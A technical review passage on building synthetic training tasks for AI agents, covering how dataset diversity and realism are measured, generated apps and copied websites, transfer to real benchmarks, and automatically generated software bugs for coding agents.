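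The fixed number of steps limits what the experiment can show about volume. The main SFT run used batches of 64, so 300 batches contain 19,200 rollouts. If these runs used the same batch size, with one rollout per item, a model given 48,000 rollouts trained on at most 40% of them, while a model given 12,000 trained on each about 1.6 times. The experiment therefore compares variety with volume for the same amount of training, and a full pass through the larger sets might have narrowed the gap.

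For RL, the team took a separate pool of 38,000 tasks and kept 3,200 that the fine-tuned model solved between one and five times in eight attempts. They then trained the model on these tasks with GRPO for 100 steps. SFT on the full four-domain set raised the average score across the nine benchmarks by 16.2 points over the original model, and RL brought the total gain to 22.2 points.

DIVE also ran SFT followed by RL on all 15 combinations of the four domains, and RL improved the average score for every one. DIVE argues that RL amplifies the benefit of diversity, because it added 4.6 points on average with one domain and 5.6 with four. The evidence for this is weak, since RL added only 3.5 points with two domains and 4.4 with three, but 6.5 with finance alone. The amount of data also grew with the number of domains in these runs, which weakens the evidence further.

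### How far the gains reached

Four of the benchmarks required tools from outside DIVE's collection. Scores on all four rose after RL, so the agent learned something about using unfamiliar tools. It improved most in fields it had already practised, rising from 2.0 to 34.0 on the Finance Agent Benchmark and from 38.4 to 57.3 on MedAgentBench. The gains were smaller on tests further from the training domains. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.8 to 18.3, and the score on Toolathlon, which has 604 tools from 32 applications, rose from 0.9 to 8.3.

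Narrow training could lower performance on other kinds of tasks. WebExplorer-8B, which other researchers had trained for web research from the same base model, scored 50.0 on GAIA but only 17.8 on MedAgentBench and 7.0 on SWE-bench Verified, both lower than the base model's scores. DIVE's agent beat it even on GAIA, scoring 61.2.

The GAIA result calls for some caution because some of DIVE's example questions came from GAIA and two other test benchmarks, HLE and BrowseComp. The generator received the questions without their answers, but it may have copied their form, so these tests were less unfamiliar than they look. The four benchmarks with outside tools supplied no examples, so their gains are better evidence of transfer.

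### Measuring diversity

DIVE's variety is easy to describe because the researchers added whole domains, but most developers need to compare sets that differ in less obvious ways. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into variety (how many kinds of item a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread across the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are).

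A common measure begins with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The measure is the average distance between all pairs:

mean distance = [2 ÷ n(n−1)] × Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j.

Here n is the number of tasks and dᵢⱼ is the distance between tasks i and j, usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

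The mean distance changes little once a set contains more than a few kinds of task. Suppose a large set has k equally common kinds, with a distance of 0 within each kind and 1 between kinds. The mean distance is then about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on sets whose diversity ranking they knew, and advise against this one. Its performance also depended on the embedding model: it was weak at detecting variety and balance with one model, but did reasonably well on both with another.

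Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology, the effective number of species. They put the similarity of every pair of items into an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and calculate the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n. These are n numbers that sum to 1 and describe how the set's variation is spread. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If all items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. If n items have nothing in common, the score is n. Two tasks with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so their score is about 1.75. In the earlier example with k kinds, the score is k. When k rises from 10 to 100, so does the score, while the mean distance rises only from 0.9 to 0.99. The user has to choose how to measure similarity. Friedman and Dieng recommend measuring quality separately, since a hundred completely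 different broken tasks would score 100.

A developer can also list the features that tasks should cover and count how many appear. Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Know*, call these features factors. Examples include the type of request and the number of changes the agent must make. They calculate:

- factor coverage: the number of a factor's possible values that occur, divided by the number possible, averaged over all factors;
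- factor balance: H ÷ log(number of possible values), averaged over all factors, where H = −Σ p log p and p is the share of tasks with each value;
- interaction coverage: the number of pairs of values that occur, divided by the number possible, averaged over chosen pairs of factors.

Suppose each bookkeeping task involves one of four document types (PDF, scan, email or spreadsheet) and one of three jobs (list, correct or reconcile). Four tasks are enough to include every document type and every job, which gives a factor coverage of 1. But they can include at most 4 of the 12 combinations, so interaction coverage is at most 0.33. Some generators aim for interaction coverage from the start by sampling from combined lists of attributes.

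The fourth measure, trajectory diversity, uses the actions in each solution and ignores the text. It labels each action as read, write, compute or transfer, and merges repeats, so "read, read, compute, write" becomes "read, compute, write". The score is H ÷ log(number of patterns), where H now uses the share of tasks with each pattern, and the number of patterns includes every pattern found in any of the sets being compared.

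### Varied wording and varied structure

Suppose a generator writes ten tasks on different subjects, such as unpaid invoices, overdue library books and missing vaccination records. In each one, the agent opens a list of what should have happened and a list of what did, finds the difference and saves it to a file.

Suppose another generator writes ten tasks about a single folder of invoices, each requiring a different pattern of actions. In one task the agent lists unpaid bills, and in another it corrects an amount and rechecks the total. For illustration, let the text similarity between any two tasks in the same set be 0.2 for the set with ten subjects and 0.8 for the set with one folder.

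| Measure | Ten subjects, one procedure | One folder, ten procedures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean text distance | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Vendi score, using text similarity | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Vendi score, using action patterns | 1 | 10 |
| Trajectory diversity | 0 | 1 |

Both rows use the same Vendi score formula, but changing the definition of similarity reverses the result. A filter that removes tasks with overlapping wording would keep all ten copies of the one procedure and might delete most of the tasks that require different procedures. To avoid this kind of mistake, *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office and coding work, doesn't count surface variants of the same workflow as additional structural diversity.

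Structural measures also miss some differences between tasks. Reducing each task to "read, compute, write" hides the fact that vaccination records and library loans may come in different formats with different errors. An agent that can handle both has learned something useful.

The choice of structural measure can also change the result a great deal. DIVE compares 48,000 of its rollouts with 48,000 from web research. The DIVE rollouts had about 20 times as many distinct tool-call sequences (25,084 versus 1,231), but only about twice as many distinct graphs of the dependencies between calls (39,810 versus 19,442).

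### Whether the scores tracked training gains

*Know What You Don't Know* introduces EvoSyn, a generator that works in rounds. It creates tasks, trains an agent on successful rollouts, finds where the agent still fails and focuses the next round on those weaknesses. It can also add a factor to its list. After the first round on CAR-Bench, a simulated in-car assistant, the agent failed 92% of tasks that needed five or more changes to the car's settings, so EvoSyn added the number of changes as a factor and generated more tasks that needed many changes.

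Yang and colleagues compared this with a generator that kept its original factors and allocation. They trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on data from each generator, and both started from the same first round of data. Each row covers all the data up to its round.

| Generator and round | Factor coverage | Interaction coverage | Trajectory diversity | Success on CAR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
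| Both, round 1 | 0.640 | 0.339 | 0.688 | 60.7% |
| Fixed, round 2 | 0.705 | 0.343 | 0.735 | 62.7% |
| Fixed, round 3 | 0.787 | 0.351 | 0.750 | 61.3% |
| EvoSyn, round 2 | 0.760 | 0.351 | 0.750 | 65.5% |
| EvoSyn, round 3 | 0.893 | 0.373 | 0.938 | 72.6% |

The measures tracked success fairly well. The researchers also tested four versions of EvoSyn with parts removed, on CAR-Bench and on an airline customer-service benchmark. On both benchmarks, the full EvoSyn and the four reduced versions ranked in the same order by factor coverage, trajectory diversity and success.

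Diversity and success did not always rise together in individual rounds. In the fixed generator's third round on CAR-Bench, all three scores in the table rose while success fell by 1.4 points. In its second round on the airline benchmark, all four diversity measures rose while success fell by 1.5 points. These drops are small and could be noise, especially since the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gains between rounds. EvoSyn's CAR-Bench gains are 4.8 and 7.1 points in the table, but 2 and 12 points elsewhere in the paper.

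In the table, the fixed generator's third-round set and EvoSyn's second-round set have identical interaction coverage and trajectory diversity, and are similar in size, at about 1,300 and 1,200 examples. The fixed set has higher factor coverage, but the agent trained on EvoSyn's set scored 4.2 points higher. The most likely reason is that EvoSyn had concentrated on tasks the agent was failing, which none of these measures reflects.

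The scoring also favored EvoSyn, because the eight factors used to measure diversity include the numbers of read and write actions, which EvoSyn had itself added as controls. Simple counts can also mislead, because larger sets tend to contain more distinct items. After three rounds on CAR-Bench, EvoSyn had 952 distinct sequences of tool calls and the fixed generator had 415. When the researchers reduced EvoSyn's set to the size of the fixed generator's, EvoSyn's count fell to about 550.

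The evidence for text measures comes mostly from training chat models. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 53 sets of 10,000 examples and compared the results with 11 diversity measures. Each measure tended to give higher scores to sets chosen by its own criterion. Their new measure, which gives more weight to differences between near neighbours, correlated with performance at 0.97, though they designed it after analysing the same sets. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025), the best measure of instruction diversity correlated with performance at only 0.42, while response length, which barely measures diversity, correlated at 0.73.

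### Relevance, categories and how much is enough

None of these formulas takes into account the work the agent will do. Adding crosswords, chess problems and medieval Latin to a bookkeeping agent's training set would raise the set's text diversity and probably its structural diversity, but might not make the agent better at bookkeeping.

However, an environment's relevance is hard to judge by its appearance. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) tested how well training in one environment transferred to others. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, transferred well even to simulated science experiments, while training on a realistic simulation of household chores transferred worst. The study covered few environments and describes its evidence as indicative.

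Coverage scores also depend on someone choosing the right categories. EvoSyn's original list for the airline benchmark left out the number of changes a task required, and the agent failed every test task that required five or more changes. A training set could have covered that list perfectly without containing any such task.

Even with relevant tasks and good categories, a developer can't use a diversity score to decide when to stop adding variety. With DIVE's training set fixed at 12,000 rollouts, adding medicine to finance raised the average by 4.8 points, then adding biology raised it by another 1.7 and academic research by another 1.5. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns as its training pool grew from 50 environments to 75 and then 85, though the last step added only ten. A developer has to train and test agents to find when more variety stops helping, and that point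 could change with the model, the training budget and the intended work.

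## Realism: generated applications and websites, and transfer to real ones

A varied training set can still be full of software and requests that the agent will never encounter in real use. Realism is harder to measure than diversity because measuring it requires real tasks to compare against, and developers have few of those for private work such as email or accounting. They rely on four kinds of evidence.

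### Four ways to measure realism

The easiest method is to have a person or a model rate how plausible each task is. *Amalgam* (2026), which concerns synthetic data in general, gives a model some real records and has it score both synthetic records and held-out real ones from 1 to 5. The real records' scores serve as a baseline. If they average only 4.2, a synthetic average of 4 is a good result.

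Ratings mostly capture surface appearance. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* found an average of 12.4 defects per site in 500 model-written websites, such as dead links and details that changed from one page to the next, even though individual pages looked plausible. Checking and repair nearly doubled the share of feasible tasks, to 94.8%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks and found that the simulated users often gave higher ratings than people did. They were also easier customers, giving more information at the start and objecting less when the conversation went wrong.

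Developers can also measure how much of a task's material is real. *WebForge* (2026) takes images, product details and news text from live websites. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills copies of websites mainly from public sources such as Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap. Other generators build office tasks around real documents. The share of real material is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure what the agent has to do or how the software behaves, such as whether the returns button in a copied shop works.

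A developer can compare a sample of real tasks with the synthetic set to see whether some feature, such as the number of steps, has the same distribution in both, or train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. In an image experiment in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a classifier separated real from generated pictures with very high confidence. These tests cover only the features someone chose to measure, and a difference may not matter to the agent. Finding no difference proves little if the sample is small. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, found no significant difference between synthetic and real-world examples of fabricated citations for six of nine types. It did not conclude that the two were equivalent, because the result could also have come from a lack of data.

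The most direct test of realism is transfer, which means training an agent on synthetic tasks and testing it on real ones. But unrealistic tasks can also transfer well, as Sokoban puzzles did, and a gain may come from extra training of any kind. Live tests are also hard to run. In experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 website copies, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live sites. Changes to websites had made 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, another live-site benchmark, out of date.

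### Applications written from scratch: Agent World Model

Agent World Model, from February 2026, uses almost no real material. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it write everything else, in this order:

1. Scenarios: the model invents applications, such as an online shop or a travel service. Filters keep those that store and change data, remove near-duplicates and limit common categories.
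2. Tasks: it writes ten requests for each application. These include details such as product IDs and assume that the user has already logged in.
3. Database: it designs the tables that the ten tasks need and fills them with sample records.
4. Tools: it writes a Python program, about 2,000 lines long on average, whose functions read and change the database. The agent can act only through these functions.
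5. Verifier: it writes code that compares the database before and after a rollout. A judging model reads this comparison along with the rollout and makes the final decision.

The pipeline runs the generated code and returns any error message to the model so it can fix the code, up to five times. Writing the tasks first gives the database and tools a definite list of requirements to meet.

The result was 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, at a cost of about $57 per hundred environments. On average, each application has 35 tools and 18 database tables but only 129 records, while a real shop might have thousands of products. The requests are also more precise than most people's, and the calendar example from the OpenEnv maintainers showed that agents do much better when an instruction gives exact identifiers.

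Wang and colleagues checked whether the applications became repetitive as the pool grew. They measured diversity using embeddings of each application's description, database and tools. Diversity stayed level, and the number of topics kept rising. If they measured diversity as the mean distance between pairs, which they report elsewhere, the level result is weak evidence, because that mean soon levels off anyway. Their comparison of the code is more convincing because it found almost no duplicated functions across environments, but two programs with different code can still require the same sequence of actions.

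GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked a sample of 100 environments for faults. GPT-5.1 judged that faults blocked 14.0% of the Agent World Model tasks, and Claude judged that they blocked 11.5%. For EnvScaler, a rival generator, the figures were 57.1% and 46.8%. The two models disagreed widely about how complete each application's tools were. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.1 gave Agent World Model an average of 3.65, and Claude gave it 4.98.

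The researchers used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the environments. The models never solved 27.1%, 23.7% and 28.2% of the tasks, respectively, during training, though the largest trained for only 32 steps. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. Many probably are, but roughly half of the unsolved tasks could be broken if faults block 11.5% to 14% of all tasks.

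The trained models were tested on three benchmarks. BFCLv3 mostly tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, τ²-bench has the agent serve simulated customers, and MCP-Universe connects the agent to real services such as maps and financial data.

| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.92 | 54.06 | 64.50 |
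| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.83 | 36.83 | 65.94 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.25 | – | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.83 | 28.96 | 22.57 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.44 | 39.39 | 33.45 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.69 | – | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.15 | 4.47 | 6.70 |
| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.70 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.38 | – | 12.29 |

Agent World Model improved every overall score, but EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with that benchmark. Agent World Model's tasks contain no conversation.

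The largest gains were on BFCLv3, and they came mainly from easy items. The 8B model gained 26.7 points on items that needed the fewest tool calls and 1.1 points on those that needed the most. Much of what it learned may therefore have been how to call tools correctly. MCP-Universe is the best test of transfer to real services, but the evidence from it is limited. Its percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, which would mean the 8B model solved 12 before training and 20 after.

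In a comparison using the same tasks and tools, running the tools as code worked better than having GPT-5 make up each tool's response. The 8B model trained with the simulated tools scored 52.53 on BFCLv3 and 6.15 on MCP-Universe, both slightly below its scores before training.

### Telling hard tasks from impossible ones

If no agent solves a task, a developer can't tell from the failures whether the task is hard or broken. *Agent World Model in the Wild*, the October 2026 successor to Agent World Model, gives some of the agents a hint.

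This generator builds a personal computer for an invented person. A coding agent plans the person's activities and adds files, messages and records one day at a time, so a task may depend on something that happened days earlier. The computers also include copies of 15 real websites from *WebHarbor*. By the last day, a computer holds about 171,600 database records on average, compared with 129 in the earlier applications. Each task requires using a graphical interface, a command line and callable tools.

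The generator writes a hint along with the task. Six agents then attempt it, three of them with the hint. They come from 18 combinations of three open-source models and six harnesses, which are the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. A task has to meet five conditions:

- At least one of the six agents succeeds, and successful agents use all three ways of acting.
- At most two of the three agents without the hint succeed.
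- Doing nothing fails.
- The verifier, a judging model and an agent that inspects the computer give the same verdict on every rollout.
- The inspecting agent keeps its verdict when the pipeline falsely claims the opposite.

If an agent succeeds with hints, the task is possible, and the attempts without hints show how hard it is. If no agent got hints, the generator would have to throw out every task that all its agents failed, including good ones.

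In one accepted task, a technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar's display wall. The agent has to find the approval in a chat, compare specifications from three files, choose between two products that differ only in their photos, add the right one to a shopping cart and message a colleague. All three agents without the hint failed, and one of the three with it succeeded.

The pipeline produced 341 tasks this way. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of rollouts without hints and 45.6% with them. In a larger test, each task was solved by at least one of 24 combinations of model and harness. This is much better evidence of solvability than a judge's opinion, but it doesn't show that anyone would ask an agent to do these tasks at work.

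The team also removed one condition at a time and trained a 4B model on the resulting tasks with SFT. With all five conditions, the model averaged 31.9 across three outside benchmarks and the team's own held-out tasks. Without the solvability condition, it averaged 29.3, although its Online-Mind2Web score rose from 38.5 to 44.9. Removing the requirement that all the judges agree lowered the average much further, to 22.6, about the same as before training. The solvability condition would probably matter more in RL, because a group of rollouts on an impossible task contains no successes.

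In the main experiment, the team trained two Qwen models on 100 rollouts from a stronger model and then used RL on other tasks. The larger model's average on eight outside benchmarks rose from 42.8 to 53.4, and the smaller one's rose from 21.8 to 30.0. With RL alone, the larger model's average reached 48.1, so about half of its gain didn't depend on imitating the stronger model. On Online-Mind2Web's live sites, excluding those that blocked the agent, the larger model improved from 69.6 to 80.8.

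### Copies of real websites: Fara-1.5

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on copied websites transfers to the originals. Fara-1.5 is a family of Microsoft browser agents that take screenshots as input and respond with clicks and typing. Most of the training rollouts came from live websites. For tasks that involve logging in, sending emails or buying things, the researchers built six applications, including an email client, a calendar and a marketplace.

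They first recorded people using the kind of application they wanted to copy. A coding agent turned the recordings into a specification and then a working site, with a database based on the life of an invented user. The email client's user, for example, works at a small IT firm, and her inbox matches her calendar and projects. Reviewers reported dead buttons and missing features, and the coding agent fixed them, usually over three to five rounds. A model that could browse both the site and its database then proposed tasks.

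Controlling the database also makes it easier to check the agent's work. If a task requires changing the database, a program lists every row that changed, and a judging model checks that the agent made all the intended changes and no others. If a task only requires finding information, the verifier compares the agent's reply with a stored answer.

Human review seems to matter when copying websites. In a pilot of 26 copied sites, *WebHarbor* found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow interactions in 14. Coding agents often overlooked these problems, which people spotted easily. Volunteers then reviewed each site two or three times, for an hour or two each time.

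The Fara-1.5 models were trained with SFT on successful rollouts from a GPT-5.4 agent. On held-out tasks from the six applications, the 9B model succeeded 71.8% of the time, close to the GPT-5.4 agent's 79.4%. The older Fara-7B, which was trained only on the open web, succeeded 18.8% of the time. The comparison with Fara-7B exaggerates the effect of the new applications, because the 9B model also had a different base model and other new training data. Still, the 9B model's result shows that a small model can learn the tasks.

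For the transfer test, Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four more sites: Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. They trained a control 9B model on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, and a second 9B model on the same data plus rollouts from the copies. They then tested both models on the live sites with WebVoyager tasks. The last column of the table gives the success rate of the fully trained Fara-1.5 model for reference.

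| Live site | Control | Control plus copies | Full Fara-1.5 training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

Practice on the copies raised success by ten points, and the score rose on every site, even though the copies differed from the live sites in layout, advertisements, loading delays and changing content. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference lowered success, or whether a less faithful copy would have worked just as well. The generator in *WebForge* adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to make its sites more like live ones.

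The result is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks, because the second model had more training data than the control. Some of the gain may have come from extra browsing practice of any kind. A better control would have been trained on an equal number of extra rollouts from unrelated sites. The test was also fairly small. WebVoyager has 643 tasks across 15 sites, or about 43 per site, so the improvement on Allrecipes amounts to around two tasks.

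Developers need copies mainly for tasks that involve logging in or doing something irreversible, but live benchmarks such as WebVoyager rarely include these tasks. The transfer result therefore mostly covers looking things up on public sites. It is still untested whether an agent that practised on the copied email client would do better with a real inbox.

### Plausible tasks that made a model worse

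Fara-1.5 trained on tasks that another agent had already completed. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, September 2026) describes training on tasks that no agent had attempted. The model trained was a search tool for agents, which can look up short written procedures, called skills, for jobs such as reading PDFs or finding fraud. The search model has to pick the right skills from a catalogue of 34,396.

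For real data, the researchers ran agents on tasks from two benchmarks, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench 2, and recorded which skills helped the agents pass the tests. This gave only 75 tasks with at least one useful skill. To get more data, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rephrase real tasks and invent new ones that called for one to four chosen skills. The main training set had 13,271 examples, of which 157 were real.

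A second model, GPT-5.5, rated each synthetic task from 1 to 5 on realism, meaning whether a real user could plausibly send it, and on three other qualities. To pass, a task needed at least 4 for realism and at least 3 for each of the others. GPT-5.5 rejected none of 1,200 rephrased tasks and 7.2% of 5,074 invented ones.

Claude Opus 4.8 re-rated 300 of the tasks, half of which GPT-5.5 had accepted and half rejected, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28. Most of the disagreement came from the 150 tasks GPT-5.5 had rejected, of which Claude accepted 102.

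The researchers also ran a statistical comparison, which gave a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.31. This measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_real(x) − F_synthetic(x)|, over all values of x.

Here F(x) is the share of values that are x or lower. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of 0.31 means that the two shares differ by 31 percentage points at some value. For example, 60% of the real values might be 0.5 or lower, compared with 29% of the synthetic ones. With 1,116 real values and 8,858 synthetic ones, a gap that large can't be due to chance.

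However, the comparison was between rewards, not tasks. The real rewards were the shares of tests that agents passed. The researchers drew the synthetic rewards from a formula and used them to weight each training example. They expected these weights to cluster more tightly than real results. The distance therefore shows that the weights didn't match real outcomes, but it doesn't measure how realistic the tasks' wording or content was.

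Training on this set improved the search model on synthetic tasks but made it worse on real ones. The table gives Recall@10, the average share of a task's correct skills that appear in the first ten results. The researchers tried the cautious method as a remedy.

| Test tasks | Before training | Standard training | Cautious training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,414 synthetic tasks | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.608 |
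| 21 real tasks, SkillsBench | 0.549 | 0.507 | 0.540 |
| 10 real tasks, Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.850 |

Murtaza and colleagues call the loss catastrophic forgetting, which happens when new training overwrites something a model could already do. The drop from 0.850 to 0.650 is large, but it comes from only ten tasks, and the paper says in one place that three of them got worse and in another that six did. Better evidence comes from six larger public search collections, where standard training lowered recall on all six. On one collection of finance questions, recall fell from 0.476 to 0.365.

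Adding an earlier version of the synthetic data to the real training data lowered recall on the 75 real tasks from 0.607 to 0.586. Wrong answers could explain this drop as easily as unrealistic tasks could. For each of 1,669 tasks written by GPT-5, the researchers took nine candidate skills and gave each a random reward, with closer matches more likely to score high. They counted any skill with a reward above 0.5 as correct. Of the 5,463 task-skill pairs this produced, 4,122 involved skills that had only ranked near the top of a search.

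To fix this, the researchers changed the model less. They trained fewer of its weights, cut the learning rate to a quarter of its previous value, and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Four different penalties worked about equally well, and with the other two changes in place the model did just as well with no penalty. The number of weights trained mattered more, since increasing it lowered recall on the ten Terminal-Bench tasks from 0.850 to 0.800.

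Cautious training prevented most of the damage but didn't improve the search model's performance on real tasks. The only improvement on those tasks came from a second model, which reorders the search results. After training on synthetic tasks, it put a correct skill in the top five for 67 of the 75 real tasks (89.3%), up from 66 (88.0%).

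## Software and machine-learning tasks made from existing work

Programming tasks can start from real software, much of which is public and comes with its own tests, whereas generators of office and web tasks have to invent most of the environment the agent works in. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) automatically broke working projects and used the broken versions as repair tasks.

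### Breaking software that works

Earlier collections of coding tasks usually began with a real bug report and then rebuilt the project as it stood when the bug was reported, which took a lot of labour. Yang and colleagues instead set up each of 128 popular Python projects once, then made hundreds of bugs in it. For each project, an agent installed the software and ran its tests, and a person spent about seven minutes checking the installation.

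They made bugs in five ways:

- **Request.** A model receives a working function and rewrites it with a subtle logical error.
- **Rewrite.** A model sees the function's name, inputs and description but not its code, and writes the code from scratch. Nobody asks for a bug, but the new version often behaves differently from the old one.
- **Mechanical change.** A program makes one of 13 kinds of edit, such as deleting a loop or swapping the two branches of a condition.
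- **Reversal.** A model takes a change that a developer once submitted to the project and removes its effects from today's code.
- **Combination.** A program merges several bugs from the same file or from neighbouring files.

A broken version becomes a task only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. About half of the broken versions met this condition. The agent succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The original code is the reference solution, so every task automatically meets the two basic checks, that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails.

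A model then writes the problem description in the style of a bug report. It is given the code change, one failing test, the test output and a real report to imitate, and told to show how to reproduce the problem without explaining the cause or naming the test. In a small comparison, training a model with these descriptions worked about as well as training it with the original human reports.

The model trained on written bug descriptions tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 later evaluation tasks, compared with 127 for the model trained with failing tests instead. However, SWE-smith leaves the failing tests in the project, where the agent can find and run them, while someone fixing a newly reported bug often has no such test.

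Creating all 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. That price includes descriptions for only about 10,000 tasks, but the total would still be below five cents per task if the rest were written at the same price per description.

### What the bugs taught

For their main result, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the tasks, then used SFT to train a 32B Qwen model on 5,016 successful rollouts. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, the best result for an open model at the time. The benchmark has known flaws, but its 500 issues are real and come from 12 projects, none of which were among the 128 used for training.

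They also trained a smaller model on 507 rollouts from each of four kinds of bug. The difficulty ratings in the table come from a model trained to predict how long a person would need. A rating of 1 means under 15 minutes and 9 means over an hour.

| Kind of bug | Tasks | Median lines changed | Mean difficulty | Score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | 17,887 | 3 | 3.3 | 5.7% |
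| Rewrite | 4,173 | 24 | 5.3 | 8.8% |
| Mechanical change | 15,641 | 5 | 3.6 | 8.6% |
| Reversal | 2,344 | 14 | 4.9 | 9.2% |
| Combination | 10,092 | 11 | 5.7 | – |

The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the low score for requested bugs stands out. Yang and colleagues found that most of those bugs were simple mix-ups between variables, even though the prompt suggested many other kinds of error.

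Mechanical changes were almost as easy, yet models learned much more from them, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on four sets of 500 rollouts, ranging from mostly easy tasks to mostly hard ones. The scores were 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend. With 700 rollouts in each set, scores rose steadily as the number of projects increased from 4 to 100, though each increase helped less than the last.

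### Bugs made by accident

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), a team based largely at Microsoft Research, tried to create bugs the way programmers usually do, by accident. In a method they call FeatAdd, they asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to think of a new feature for a project and add it without breaking anything else. If an existing test then failed, they kept the result as a bug. Otherwise, the agent kept changing the code until a test failed. For comparison, they told the same agent to plant subtle bugs deliberately, a method they call BugInstruct. Both methods used SWE-smith's 128 projects.

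The table compares these bugs with SWE-smith's, real issues, and R2E-Gym, a collection made by reversing real code changes. For the last column, the researchers trained a 32B Qwen model on 5,621 rollouts from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, then on about 1,200 more from a single source. Without the extra rollouts, the model scored 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of bugs | Files changed | Tokens in the change | Claude Sonnet 4 success | GPT-5 success | Score after extra training |
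| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (real issues) | 1.2 | 394 | 66.9% | 65.7% | – |
| R2E-Gym | 2.6 | 353 | 63.5% | 68.7% | 50.7% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | 598 | 65.9% | 77.5% | 50.5% |
| BugInstruct | 1.3 | 435 | 54.6% | 67.8% | 49.9% |
| FeatAdd | 4.2 | 4,376 | 41.4% | 53.4% | 51.9% |

Accidental bugs were much larger and harder than deliberate ones, and training on them improved models slightly more. Sonwane and colleagues describe the benefit as 2% better performance from half the data, but this comparison used equal amounts of extra data. The advantage over SWE-smith was 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, averaged over three runs. With a 14B model, SFT on the accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although RL on them raised it to 42.2%.

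The best 32B model, FrogBoss, scored 54.6% after training on about 9,000 rollouts from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and FeatAdd. It was trained on more data than the other models, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of accidental bugs.

### Whether natural bugs teach more

Sonwane and colleagues attribute FeatAdd's advantage to its resemblance to real development. Its mix of bug types was closer to that of real projects than SWE-smith's, which had a heavy skew towards logic errors. But FeatAdd's changes were about eleven times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, because each one contains a whole new feature. SWE-smith's bugs were more realistic in size. R2E-Gym's bugs came from changes that people had actually made, but models learned no more from them than from SWE-smith's.

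In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to make bugs and to repair them. When they simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, and it learned least from these. Telling it to delete large pieces of code worked better, although real bugs seldom look like that. Mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best.

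The same model improved more than one trained by RL on human-written issues in the same projects, which is evidence against the idea that models always learn more from natural tasks. But the two models also practised different skills. The first learned to create bugs as well as fix them, and when Wei and colleagues trained a model only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs, it did worse.

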